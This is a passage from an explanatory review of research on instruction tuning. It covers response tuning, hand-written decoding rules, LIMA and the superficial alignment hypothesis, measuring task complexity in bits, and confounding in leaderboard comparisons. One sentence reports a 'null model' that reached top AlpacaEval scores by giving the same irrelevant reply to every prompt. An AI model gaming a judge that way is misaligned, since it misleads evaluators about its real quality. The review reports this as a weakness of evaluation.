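| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1 | 6.3 |

Every model except the chess model won more than 10% of its comparisons, the level that Hewitt and colleagues associate with reasonable responses. A model trained only to write poems did not answer every request with a poem. Most replies showed only traces of the narrow training. Recipes in the training data begin with a hyphenated list of ingredients, and the recipe model also began an answer about the names of US states with a hyphen. The mathematics model ended ordinary answers with four hash signs and a number, the format GSM8K uses for final answers.

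The more a request resembled the training problems, the more the mathematics model kept to their style. It used the dataset's notation throughout on requests very close to school mathematics, and mostly gave general answers elsewhere. Hewitt and colleagues therefore warn that a company tuning a base model for one job may end up with a general chatbot and should test it as one.

The differences between the four successful tasks are hard to interpret, because the datasets differ in size and the poems are famous enough that the base models may have memorised some of them in pretraining. But the chess data, unlike the other four datasets, never shows a request in ordinary language being answered. Its prompts contain two players' ratings, and its responses contain moves in chess notation. In the other four tasks, the prompts are requests or questions, or close to them, such as "Write a poem called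 The Phoenix and the Turtle" and "Recipe for Miso-Butter Roast Chicken", and the responses do what the prompts ask.

The lack of ordinary language in the chess fine-tuning data could explain the model's failure just as well as the predictable openings that Hewitt and colleagues suspect. Fine-tuning on chess games with varied openings, or on questions about chess with answers in prose, would be a useful control.

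The successful tasks show that tuning can work on narrow data, and response tuning shows that it can work on data without instructions. These results don't show that it can work on data that is both narrow and without instructions. A thousand mathematics questions with solutions may be enough because they teach a model that a request should get an answer, while a thousand varied responses may be enough because they teach it what answers look like.

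### Three rules written by hand

Since such different kinds of training lead to similar behaviour, Hewitt and colleagues suspected that only a simple change separates a base model from one that answers. They tried to write that change down without training anything. Their adapter is a second, very crude language model made of three rules, which they multiplied with the base model:

p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) · p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

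Here w is a possible next token, x is the text so far, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. A token is likely only if both models assign it a reasonable probability. The rules give each token a score, and each point multiplies the token's probability by about 2.7, relative to a token with a score of zero.

| Rule | Score | Effect | Win rate without the rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the reply eventually | 15 × (tokens so far ÷ 250) for the end-of-sequence token | After 100 tokens, stopping is 403 times more likely | 10.4 |
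| Don't repeat | −1.5 for every token already in the reply | A used token is 4.5 times less likely | 14.3 |
| Adjust 15 tokens throughout | From −6 for "should" to +1 for list and heading marks | From 403 times less likely to 2.7 times more likely | 16.3 |

With all three rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons with its instruction-tuned version, compared with 2.4% without them. The best single-task training raised Llama's win rate to about the same level as the three rules did.

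Each rule deals with a particular failure. Hewitt and colleagues found that base models go on too long, repeat the template's formatting, and tend to produce strings such as "I don't know". Their 15 token adjustments therefore include lowering the scores of "I", "We" and the angle bracket that opens a template marker. They banned repetition after seeing models write a reasonable first sentence and then several variations on it.

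Removing the rules one at a time lowers the score by 14.0, 10.1 and 8.1 points. These drops add up to 32.2 points, although the three rules together added only 22.0. Each rule has a larger effect when the others are present, so no way of dividing the 22.0 points among them would be a finding about the model.

None of the rules depends on what the user asked. The score for "should" is the same after a question about kickball as after one about Broadway actors, so everything in the reply that relates to the request must come from the base model. This is the clearest evidence that pretraining can supply a usable link between instructions and responses. Hewitt and colleagues call the adapter a "constructive proof" that simple operations can produce some instruction-following, and add that single-task tuning probably does not teach models these particular rules.

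Hewitt and colleagues, however, chose the rules after seeing how base models fail, and adjusted the rules' weights on 56 practice instructions. They relied on their own knowledge of good replies instead of training data. The experiment shows that a small change is enough if someone knows which change to make, but not how hard that change would be to find without such knowledge.

A base model still needs some adaptation to make answers more likely than the alternatives, whether that is LIMA, a thousand mathematics problems, three rules or the worked examples in URIAL's prompt.

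The methods also differ in quality. The adapter's win rate against the ordinary instruction-tuned model is 24.4%, so the judge chooses the ordinary model's reply about three times out of four. Even a win rate of 50% would only have meant that the adapter matched a small, lightly tuned model. Hewitt and colleagues print three of the adapter's replies and consider only one, about the rules of kickball, a really good answer.

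### Answering and obeying exactly

A judge's preference doesn't reliably show whether a model followed its instructions. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 demonstration in which a "null model" that gives the same irrelevant response to every prompt reached top scores on AlpacaEval. The paper's own experiments therefore use IFEval.

This weakness of the judge does little to explain Hewitt and colleagues' results. Their chess-tuned Llama also answered nearly everything with irrelevant text, and its win rate was only 2.1%. An irrelevant response has to exploit the judge to win, and nobody trained the response-tuned models to do that. The human ratings in An and colleagues' experiments are further evidence against this explanation, since people found most of the replies acceptable.

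But an acceptable reply can still miss part of the request. An and colleagues used InFoBench, a benchmark that splits each of 500 instructions into separate requirements and counts how many a response meets. Llama-3.1-8B met 77% of the requirements after training on instruction-response pairs and 69% after training on responses alone, which means it missed about a third more of them when trained only on responses. For Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 79% and 74%.

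One instruction asked for five exam questions about thermodynamics, each followed by at least two keywords in brackets with a semicolon between them. The model trained on pairs did this. The response-tuned model wrote suitable questions and keywords, but separated the keywords with commas and put them before the questions. A judge rating helpfulness might hardly notice these errors, but a program that checks constraints would mark the response wrong.

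Instruction-response pairs plausibly matter more for such details because only the instruction states that they are required. A response with keywords in brackets doesn't show that the brackets were requested. A model trained on responses alone therefore can't learn from them that a semicolon was required, and has to rely on whatever pretraining taught it about following specifications.

Breadth may matter more here as well. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* takes the higher IFEval scores from its full dataset as a sign that learning to follow checkable constraints requires wide coverage, and depends less on the quality of each example than knowledge and reasoning do. That interpretation goes a little beyond the experiment, because the full dataset was larger as well as broader than the selected subsets.

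Narrow training can even weaken a model's ability to follow instructions. *InstructReplay* (2026) further trained three instruction-tuned models on 9,600 question–answer pairs from specialised fields. The answers in those pairs averaged about 30 tokens, compared with about 340 for the original models' answers to general instructions. After the training, the models' answers to general instructions became shorter too. Across 60 trained versions, those with the largest drops in answer length also tended to have the largest drops in IFEval score (a rank correlation of 0.77).

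In one case, SmolLM3 wrote a letter in lowercase, as instructed. After the extra training, it replied with a single sentence that broke the lowercase rule. Much the same kind of data that gets a base model to answer at all can therefore make a tuned model worse at following instructions. Narrow training helps a base model because it starts with almost no tendency to reply. SmolLM3 already had that tendency and learned to give short answers.

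## How much does fine-tuning add to what pretraining supplied?

If a thousand mathematics problems or three hand-written rules can get a base model to answer requests, fine-tuning may only bring out what the model already learned in pretraining. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced this idea in *LIMA* as the superficial alignment hypothesis. They proposed that alignment, the training that follows pretraining, teaches a model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model is trained on text in many formats, and on this view fine-tuning selects the one in which a helpful assistant answers a question.

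If tuning only selects a format, a small number of good examples should be enough to do it. This can be tested.

### A thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues collected 1,000 pairs of prompts and responses. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves in the even tone of a helpful assistant, and took 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They then fine-tuned a LLaMA base model with 65 billion parameters on these pairs. They picked the final checkpoint by hand because the model's predictions of unseen text got worse during training while its answers got better.

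Crowd workers then compared responses to 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's response at least as good as GPT-4's on 43% of the prompts, Claude's on 46%, Bard's on 58%, and DaVinci003's on 65%. DaVinci003 is an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. LIMA also tended to beat the same base model fine-tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

These results show that fine-tuning on the 1,000 examples worked better than fine-tuning on 52,000 others, which a language model had written and which were probably of lower quality individually. They don't show how much the 1,000 examples added to pretraining, because the untuned LLaMA was not included in the comparison.

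Smaller experiments with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA tested quantity and quality separately. Using up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve helpfulness, which ChatGPT graded from 1 to 6. Filtering the examples for quality and style raised the score by half a point. Adding only 30 dialogues to LIMA's 1,000 training examples raised the share of excellent replies in ten test conversations from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Extra examples helped much more when they showed something missing from the existing data than when they resembled it.

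### What more examples add

The plateau in helpfulness doesn't hold for every test. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on growing datasets and scored them on tests with checkable answers. The scores kept rising, roughly according to

score = a · D^(1/b)

where D is the number of examples, and a and b are constants fitted for each model and task. A larger b means a flatter curve. These values follow from their fits for Llama-3-8B:

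| Training data and test | b | Score at 100 examples | Score at 5,000 examples | Gain from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, tested on GSM8K | 7.66 | 35.5 | 59.2 | 35% |
| Requests with many constraints (Conifer), tested on IFEval | 11.90 | 45.7 | 63.5 | 21% |
| Ordinary requests (Dolly), tested on IFEval | 21.12 | 38.5 | 46.3 | 12% |

Instruction-following therefore improves with more data too, though more slowly than mathematics, and it improves faster when the training requests state constraints like those in the test. Doubling a score takes 2ᵇ times as much data, which is about 200 times for mathematics and 3,800 times for Conifer. The formula gives a score of zero for zero examples, so we can't use it to estimate what the base model could do.

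A second experiment fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on either LIMA's data or mathematics problems, with 1,000 examples in each case. The LIMA model scored 14.7% on GSM8K and the mathematics model scored 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same questions, it preferred the LIMA model's for 84.4% of them and the mathematics model's for 0.24%. A judge that rewards the style of a good assistant can miss that most of the answers are wrong. LIMA's own evidence came from human and machine preferences, so it was bound to favour the view that fine-tuning adds little besides style.

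Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the mistakes by type. Formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew to its full size. They conclude that models can improve their reasoning in post-training, "or learn to apply it effectively", which is a very different claim. The models had no worked examples in their prompts, and Alajrami and colleagues measured 56.3% on GSM8K for the untuned Llama-3.1-8B, a slightly later model. Much of the gain from the mathematics training may therefore have come from eliciting ability the models already had.

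The evidence on new facts is more direct. Raghavendra and colleagues wrote questions about 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's training data ended. Some were about the event itself, such as which artist had the most streamed song of 2023. Others required a further step, such as naming that artist's father. Fine-tuning the base model on the events raised its accuracy on the direct questions from 8% to 65%, so fine-tuning can add knowledge. Its accuracy on the two-step questions reached only 37%, compared with 55% for a model first trained on multi-step questions. That earlier training helped the model use the new facts even though it included nothing about the events.

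### Changing only the output layer

The dispute so far is about how many examples tuning needs. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, asked instead how much of the network has to change. A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, h, through dozens of layers. A final layer, the matrix W, converts h into a score for every possible next token:

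scores = W · h

Chen and colleagues kept the base model's computation of h fixed and trained only an addition to W. They trained it to match the fully tuned model's next-token probabilities. The altered model could therefore assign different probabilities to words, but it had to compute them from the base model's processing of the text. They define whatever this method can recover as superficial.

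| Model | GSM8K (%) | TruthfulQA, true and informative answers (%) | Toxicity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base | 3.7 | 34 | 0.77 |
| Llama-2-7B, new output layer | 14.0 | 66 | 0.00 |
| Llama-2-7B, official chat version | 23.0 | 68 | 0.00 |
| Llama-2-13B, base | 6.6 | 23 | 0.85 |
| Llama-2-13B, new output layer | 22.6 | 55 | 0.00 |
| Llama-2-13B, official chat version | 32.4 | 71 | 0.00 |

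The new output layer removed all of the measured toxicity, but it recovered only 53% of the gain in mathematics for the smaller model and 62% for the larger one. On one problem, which asked for the total price of three kinds of pastry, the untuned model added the three prices per dozen and ignored the quantities. With the new output layer, it worked step by step and found the correct subtotals of 204, 160 and 330, but added them to get 894. The chat version got the correct total, 694.

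The new layer matched the chat version almost perfectly over the first ten or so tokens of a reply and less well after that. This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that tuning changes the opening of a reply more than the rest.

Chen and colleagues infer that the remaining gap reflects deeper abilities to reason and to combine information from the context. The gap shows that a new output layer isn't enough, but the base model may still have had those abilities, since worked examples in the prompt can change how the earlier layers process a question. In Bigoulaeva and colleagues' tests, the base Llama-2-13B scored 58.2% on GSM8K with such examples, well above the chat version's 32.4% here. The output layer is also large, with about 131 million weights in Llama-2-7B.

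### Counting bits

A thousand examples, one layer and a three-example prompt all sound small, but nobody can compare them without a common unit. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, use the length of a computer program. A task consists of possible inputs, a probability for each, and a rule that scores the output. For school mathematics, an input might be "how many fruits are three apples and two oranges?", and the answer "five" scores 1. The score of a program is its average over the inputs. For a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

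C(T, δ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T

C(T, δ | θ) = the same, for programs that may also use the weights θ

information in θ about the task = C(T, δ) − C(T, δ | θ)

A program that solves 90% of school mathematics problems without a language model would have to contain all the necessary information about English and arithmetic. If it could use a good model's weights, it might need only a short prompt and a few lines of code. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that for many complex tasks, access to a pretrained model makes the shortest program that achieves a high score very short. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled cutoff for "short" or "high", so they plot the best score they can reach at each program length.

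They build the programs in three ways:

| The program contains | What it does | What determines its length |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed training examples | Unpacks them, fine-tunes the model on them, then answers | The number of examples and how well the model predicts them |
| An adapter | Adds small, already trained matrices to the model, as in LoRA | The number of added weights, usually at 16 bits each |
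| A compressed prompt | Puts examples, and sometimes an explanation, before each request | The length of the prompt and how well the model predicts it |

The model compresses text by storing each token in −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it gives that token, so predictable text takes up less space. LIMA's dataset has about 750,000 tokens. At an assumed average of 2 bits per token, it would take up 1.5 million bits, or roughly 190 kilobytes.

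The measured lengths are only upper bounds. If a program of a million bits works, the complexity is at most a million bits, but a shorter program may exist, and no general procedure can find the shortest one. The scores are only lower bounds on what is possible at a given length, because a better method might score higher. C(T, δ) can't be measured either, since that would require finding the best possible program that uses no model. The third quantity, the information that pretraining supplied, is therefore unknown.

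The length also excludes the work of finding the program. For IFEval, Vergara-Browne and colleagues had a heavily post-trained model, Olmo3 32B Thinking, write answers, and kept the ones that passed the checks as 37,000 training examples. If an adapter is trained on all of these examples, the length still includes only the adapter's weights.

### What the programs achieved

Some very short programs worked well. A 4,358-bit program raised Olmo3-32B's score on GSM8K to 72.2%, whereas none of the three unadapted pretrained models had scored above 29.6%. Most of a program that short is probably the script that runs the model. On English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3-7B's score from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation.

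On IFEval, which tests instruction-following, the models reached their best scores with programs a little over 10 million bits long. Olmo3-7B needed about 25 million bits, or 3 megabytes, to reach its best score of 68.5%. That program is tiny compared with the 23.7 terabytes of text the model was pretrained on, but it's thousands of times longer than the program for translation.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also applied their methods to untrained networks with random weights. This gives a real counterpart to the invented table of four scores with and without pretraining and fine-tuning. "Adaptation" here includes prompts as well as training.

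| Olmo3-7B | No adaptation | Best adaptation found |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, random weights | At most 1.1 | 1.1 |
| GSM8K, pretrained weights | Between 2.6 and 29.6 | 67.6 |
| IFEval, random weights | At most 26.6 | 26.6 |
| IFEval, pretrained weights | Plotted, no figure printed | 68.5 |

On GSM8K, adaptation added between 38.0 and 65.0 points across all three pretrained models, and at most 1.1 points without pretraining. This gives a rough estimate of between 36.9 and 65.0 points for the interaction between pretraining and adaptation. Most of the final score on mathematics needed both.

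For IFEval, write B for the unadapted score of the pretrained model and R for that of the random one. Then

interaction = (68.5 − B) − (26.6 − R) = 41.9 − (B − R)

B − R is the effect of pretraining alone on the score. If it were 10 points, the interaction would be 31.9 points. The effect of pretraining on the adapted model is 41.9 points, but the effect of adaptation on the pretrained model is unknown without B.

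A network with no pretraining can score 26.6% on IFEval, a test of following instructions. Meaningless text can satisfy many of IFEval's rules, such as the ban on commas, whereas GSM8K requires a particular number, which is much harder to produce by accident. So an IFEval score of 26.6% is compatible with understanding no instructions, and a base model's score on this test should be compared with that floor instead of with zero.

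### Before and after post-training

Vergara-Browne and colleagues then repeated the measurements on post-trained versions of the models. The best scores rose, with SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, going from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. Program length changed more. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed 2.5 × 10⁷ bits for its best IFEval score, while the post-trained version gained little from programs longer than about 10⁴ bits, just over a kilobyte. They describe this as a collapse in complexity, in which pretraining makes a high score possible and post-training makes it easy to reach.

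The measure counts only what a user still has to add, so it doesn't show that post-training changed the model by just a kilobyte. Olmo3's post-training used about 45 billion tokens, and whatever the model learned from them is now in the weights, which the program can use but the measure doesn't count.

Training for these specific tests may also have contributed to the collapse. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that the post-training of both models included training data for GSM8K and IFEval. To allow for this, they ran the same comparison on translation and on an inference task, but the caveat still applies to the IFEval result.

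The difference between the two versions also includes everything the model learned in mid-training, because the "pretrained" Olmo3 in these experiments is the checkpoint from before that stage. Ettinger and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter model's average score on mathematics rose from 23.5 to 59.8 during mid-training, then fell to 54.4 after training on long documents. Its average for answering questions in free text changed little, from 68.5 to 71.3 and then 72.5. Some of the collapse on GSM8K is therefore probably due to changes made before post-training began. IFEval is harder to judge, because none of these averages measures whether a model follows constraints.

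### How the two objections fare

Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply to Raghavendra's team that the claim must include a target score. On some tasks, the last few points may require any amount of extra information, even if a short program can achieve most of the score. A program the size of an ordinary image file brought Olmo3-32B to 78.4% on GSM8K, and their largest programs did little better.

They reply to Chen and colleagues that the output layer is not a natural boundary for what counts as superficial. When they trained only that layer of Olmo3-7B, the resulting programs were long and scored low. An adapter spread across the whole network scored higher with fewer bits.

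The second reply is convincing. If a few kilobytes added throughout the network can produce a skill, the failure of one large layer to produce it is weak evidence that the skill came from tuning. The first reply works partly by changing the claim. LIMA's hypothesis was that tuning teaches format, and Raghavendra's team had evidence against that, since reasoning errors kept falling after the format was right. The new version doesn't mention format. A short program might teach a style, a method of reasoning or a fact, and counting its bits doesn't show which. The new version also sets no limit on the program's length, so it is hard to say what result would refute it.

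### The same tuning after more pretraining

If fine-tuning draws on what pretraining supplied, the same fine-tuning should achieve more on a model with more pretraining. Sun and Dredze (2024), in *Amuro & Char*, tested this on OLMo-1B, whose developers had published checkpoints from throughout its pretraining. They fine-tuned each checkpoint in the same way, separately on individual tasks, such as summarising and paraphrase detection, and on a general instruction dataset. They then compared each tuned model with the checkpoint it started from, giving both four worked examples in the prompt.

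The tests fell into two groups. On some, the base model improved during pretraining. On others, including a summarisation test and the inference test MNLI, its score never moved. These are the average gains from fine-tuning, in points out of 100:

| Pretraining step | Tests the base model learned in pretraining | Tests it did not learn in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.8 | 6.2 |
| 18,000 | 4.8 | 14.9 |
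| 342,000 | 0.4 | 28.6 |
| 505,000 | 3.0 | 30.4 |
| Final | −0.5 | 29.0 |

On the second group, the gain from the same tuning grew almost fivefold, although the base model's scores had stayed flat. Sun and Dredze conclude that pretraining had improved the model in a way that only fine-tuning revealed. Someone who compared the base model with its tuned version only at the final checkpoint would have credited all 29 points to fine-tuning. For most of the run, Sun and Dredze's averages show later checkpoints gaining more from tuning than earlier ones, although they write the opposite.

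The flat scores may partly reflect how the models were tested, since a test on which a model can only guess won't show modest progress. On MNLI, the final base model was right 32.7% of the time when it had to choose among three labels, which is about chance, and was never right when it could write freely.

Tuned versions of early checkpoints did well only when the test prompt had the same layout as the tuning data. Tuned versions of later checkpoints did about as well when the prompt instead explained the task in an ordinary sentence. This suggests that the ability to use an instruction came from continued pretraining. The evidence comes from one small model and from standard tests rather than open-ended requests, so it is suggestive at best for chatbots.

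### More tuning of one model

Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers*, instead varied the amount of fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a programming model, on portions ranging from 5% to 100% of a dataset of 75,000 coding instructions. They then trained the model that had seen all 75,000 on increasing portions of a second set of 110,000.

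| Training so far | HumanEval (write a function) | DS-1000 (data science) | BigCodeBench (complete a program) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 39.7 |
| 5% of the first set | 81.7 | 12.7 | 38.0 |
| All of the first set | 78.0 | 14.6 | 38.2 |
| Plus 20% of the second set | 81.7 | 33.2 | 31.9 |
| Plus all of the second set | 81.7 | 37.9 | 27.9 |

The HumanEval results seem to support the superficial alignment hypothesis. Training on about 3,750 examples worked as well as training on 185,000, and the dips in between amount to a few problems out of 164. But the DS-1000 results seem to contradict it, because the score more than doubled after the model had already seen 75,000 instructions. That score jumped at the start of the second set, which suggests that the kind of data mattered more than the amount. However, the second set always came after the first, so the experiment can't separate the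 two.

Chang and colleagues did not score the base model on the tests that use a chat template, so the results for HumanEval and DS-1000 lack the most interesting comparison, between no fine-tuning examples and 3,750. Earlier Qwen base models also had instruction data in their pretraining, and if this one did too, it had already seen such data before it was fine-tuned on the first 5%.

The score on BigCodeBench dropped by nearly 12 points over the two sets. In this test, the model continues an unfinished program, which is what a base model does naturally. On three tests of filling a gap in the middle of a program, the average fell slightly, from 66.1 to 64.6.

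### Small causes and large effects

"Fine-tuning adds little" can therefore mean that it needs few examples, that it needs few bits, or that it changes behaviour only slightly. LIMA supports the claim about examples, at least for answers that people like, and the short programs support the claim about bits. Neither supports the claim that fine-tuning changes behaviour only slightly.

Fewer training examples don't always mean fewer bits of information. A LIMA training example is around 750 tokens long and can hold far more information than a short arithmetic problem. A small adapter can still take tens of thousands of examples to train.

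Neither quantity limits the effect on behaviour. In an extreme case, Hewitt and colleagues raised a base model's win rate about tenfold with three simple rules. One rule adjusts 15 tokens. Picking each token from Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000 takes 15 bits, so the rule needs 225 bits, plus a little more for the weights.

Small amounts of tuning can also have large unwanted effects. In Chen and colleagues' tests, training Llama-2-7B on LIMA's examples raised its harmfulness score on dangerous requests from 3.84 to 4.63, while the official chat version scored 1.00, the lowest in the comparison. LIMA has only 13 examples about unsafe requests, and a model that has learned to answer requests will probably answer dangerous ones too. Sun and Dredze found that tuning OLMo-1B on classification tasks lowered its scores on writing tasks by an average of 61.4%.

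A small addition to the fine-tuning data can improve a model's answers on some kinds of text and make them worse on others. In *Represented but misread*, a more recent study, Laubrock (2026) asked language models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. On average, post-training had made six models worse at telling the two apart. He then fine-tuned models on datasets that were identical except for 2,000 correctly labelled news texts. With the labels, the answers improved for newspaper and textbook passages but became systematically wrong for chat messages, where the models were more likely to classify human messages as AI-written than messages an AI had written. Laubrock also traced the effect of ordinary post-training in two models and found that it depended on changes in the early layers.

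## Why can correlations across released models mislead?

Training a model both with and without a stage is expensive, but public leaderboards have already scored thousands of finished models. The best known for open models was the Open LLM Leaderboard, run by the company Hugging Face. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) analysed its scores for 4,576 models on six benchmarks, including IFEval. Tuned models tend to score higher on IFEval than base models of similar size and training, but the difference isn't necessarily the effect of tuning.

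Correlations across released models are weak evidence of what tuning causes, because nobody chose at random which models to tune. More people tune strong base models, and they probably have better data and bigger budgets. Qwen2.5-14B alone was the base for 332 of the leaderboard's entries. In a blog post about the study, Jin and colleagues suggest that Qwen models are popular because tuning improves them a lot and the improvement is easy to see. If so, people choose a base model partly for the size of the effect that the leaderboard is supposed to measure.

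Model families differ in many ways at once, including data, size, release date and training objective. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Krishnan and Feuerriegel, 2026) argues that records from model development are often confounded in this way and that developers rarely use the statistical methods that could help.

### An invented leaderboard

**The following example is invented.** A leaderboard lists 150 models from two families. Tuning has no effect on the test score in either family.

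| | Base models | Tuned models | Score of every model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong family | 10 | 90 | 60 |
| Weak family | 40 | 10 | 30 |

The tuned models average (90 × 60 + 10 × 30) / 100 = 57 points, and the base models average (10 × 60 + 40 × 30) / 50 = 36. The tuned models lead by 21 points only because people preferred to tune the strong family.

The same mechanism can hide a real effect. Suppose instead that tuning adds 5 points to every model, but people mostly tune the weak family, perhaps because its models are small and take little compute to run. If the strong family has 40 base and 10 tuned models, and the weak family has 10 base and 90 tuned, the tuned models average 38 and the base models 54, so tuning would appear to lower scores by 16 points.

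Comparing models within each family gives the right answer in both cases because family is the only confounder in the example. On a real leaderboard, the quality of the tuning also varies, so a family that gains more from tuning may just have had better tuning.

### Newer models and identical preparation

Release date can mislead as well. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 base models from between 2021 and mid-2024, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They split the models at November 2023, because developers' reports began around then to mention practices such as putting instruction data into pretraining. They estimated each model's pretraining compute from its size and number of training tokens, and fitted

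accuracy = chance level + α · max(0, log compute − c) + θ · newer

where c is the point at which scores start to rise above chance, and "newer" is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the rest. The coefficient θ is then the advantage of a newer model over an older one with the same compute. It came to 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 points on GSM8K.

One explanation is that developers had learned to train more capable models with the same amount of computation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected instead that newer models had been trained more on the kinds of task in the tests. They call this "training on the test task", and it can happen without any test questions appearing in the training data.

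To check, they fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data and tested them again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Older models gained much more from this than newer ones, and the estimated advantage of newer models fell to −0.4 points on MMLU and 0.0 on GSM8K. The standard error for GSM8K was 3.2 points, so the results are still compatible with an advantage of about 6 points on that benchmark.

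In a second experiment, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues deliberately created the gap by tuning copies of the older models on the task data and comparing them with the untuned originals. The tuned copies led the originals by slightly more than the newer models had led the older ones. Tuning both groups on the same data then removed the lead.

Changing the format of a test could also create or remove the gap. ARC and HellaSwag, two other question sets, are usually scored by which answer text the model gives the highest probability, and newer models had no significant advantage on them. When the researchers instead listed the options and asked for a letter, as in MMLU, the newer models had a large advantage. On MMLU, that advantage disappeared when the options were no longer listed. The newer models were evidently better at the multiple-choice format, but these results are not evidence that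 they had more knowledge.

The same 56 models also differ when split by language. At equal compute, models trained on both English and Chinese scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 12 points higher on GSM8K than models trained mainly on English. After identical tuning, there was again no significant difference, so the original correlation alone could mislead someone into concluding that training on Chinese text helps with school mathematics.

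The study found the same pattern, with a smaller gap, in 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, so comparing only tuned models doesn't avoid the problem. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) recommends giving every model the same tuning as a default part of benchmarking.

### When identical tuning removes a real effect

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues state the assumptions behind their adjustment. In simplified form, they suppose that

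accuracy = f(compute) + ψ · newer + γ · T

where T is the amount of practice a model has had at the task, which nobody can observe directly. Newer models tend to have a higher T. If tuning brings every model to the same T, the last term no longer differs between them, and only ψ is left to separate newer from older models.

Identical tuning doesn't automatically bring models to the same T, because some start with more and adding the same amount to each preserves the difference. The adjustment works only if further training on the task stops helping after a certain point and the tuning takes every model past it. Older models caught up, which is some evidence that this happened on MMLU and GSM8K.

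The practice also has to match the test. On MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, the same multiple-choice tuning reduced the newer models' lead by only 19%, to 2.4 points. Most of the tuning questions had four options, and cutting the test questions down to four shrank the remaining lead to 1.6 points, which was no longer statistically significant. On the hardest problems from MATH, tuning reduced the lead by a third. The remaining lead in such cases could reflect a real difference in ability or a mismatch between the tuning and the test.

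Tuning the newer and older models differently could also have skewed the comparison. Several of the newer models lost accuracy at the standard learning rate, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave them a lower one. They then searched for the best rate for each newer model without changing the rates for the older ones. The difference between the two groups on MMLU moved only from −0.5 to 0.5 points.

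Even when the adjustment works, it shows only whether anything besides practice separates the models. A newer model's extra practice results from how its developers trained it, so it is part of the total effect of their choices. Anyone who wants to know how well a base model solves school mathematics at release should therefore count all 19 points.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did not test instruction-following. Instruction-tuning every model before testing it would hide whether instruction data in pretraining makes base models answer requests, because nearly all the models would answer after tuning. Heavy tuning could also teach the ability itself, so after 600,000 mathematics problems, a model's score may depend less on what it learned in pretraining.

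### Inferring an order among abilities

Jin and colleagues tried to work out from the leaderboard which abilities affect which. Correlations across all models are little help with this, because models that are good at one thing tend to be good at everything. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single dimension accounts for most of the variation in a dataset of 39 benchmarks. A correlation between IFEval and mathematics scores is therefore not evidence that one ability helps the other.

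Jin and colleagues treat the base model as a common confounder, because a stronger base can raise all the scores of the models tuned from it. They identified the bases of 3,360 entries from names, architectures and sizes, and compared models that shared a base. Their main analysis covers more than 1,500 models. It assumes that a few hidden abilities z produce the six benchmark scores x:

x = G · z

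zᵢ = weighted sum of the abilities before it + its own independent source

The matrix G, which converts abilities into scores, must be the same for every base, but the weights between abilities can differ. An arrow from one ability to another means that improving the first would also improve the second.

The method finds the abilities and their order in three steps:

1. **Separate the sources.** For each base, a technique called independent component analysis looks for weighted sums of the scores that are statistically independent of each other. The sources must not follow a normal distribution, because different combinations of independent normal variables can look equally independent.
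2. **Compare the bases.** If one matrix G applies to all of them, the results must share a structure. The first ability depends only on its own source, the second on the first two sources, and so on. The algorithm tries every possible order.
3. **Keep the best order.** It chooses the one that leaves the least mixing between the sources, on a measure where 0 is a perfect fit. The chosen model scored 0.04.

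The resulting order is general ability, then instruction-following, then advanced mathematics. Jin and colleagues named the three factors after the benchmarks each factor tracks most closely, which are BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), IFEval and the hardest MATH problems.

### How far to trust the arrows

The low score of 0.04 is less impressive than it looks, because it comes from the four base models that fitted best: Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. Jin and colleagues left out Qwen2-7B because including it worsened the fit. When they added two smaller models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the first factor became a trade-off between general reasoning and instruction-following. In their blog post, they acknowledge that the arrow from general ability to instruction-following is therefore sensitive to the choice of base models, and they describe the arrow to mathematics as more robust.

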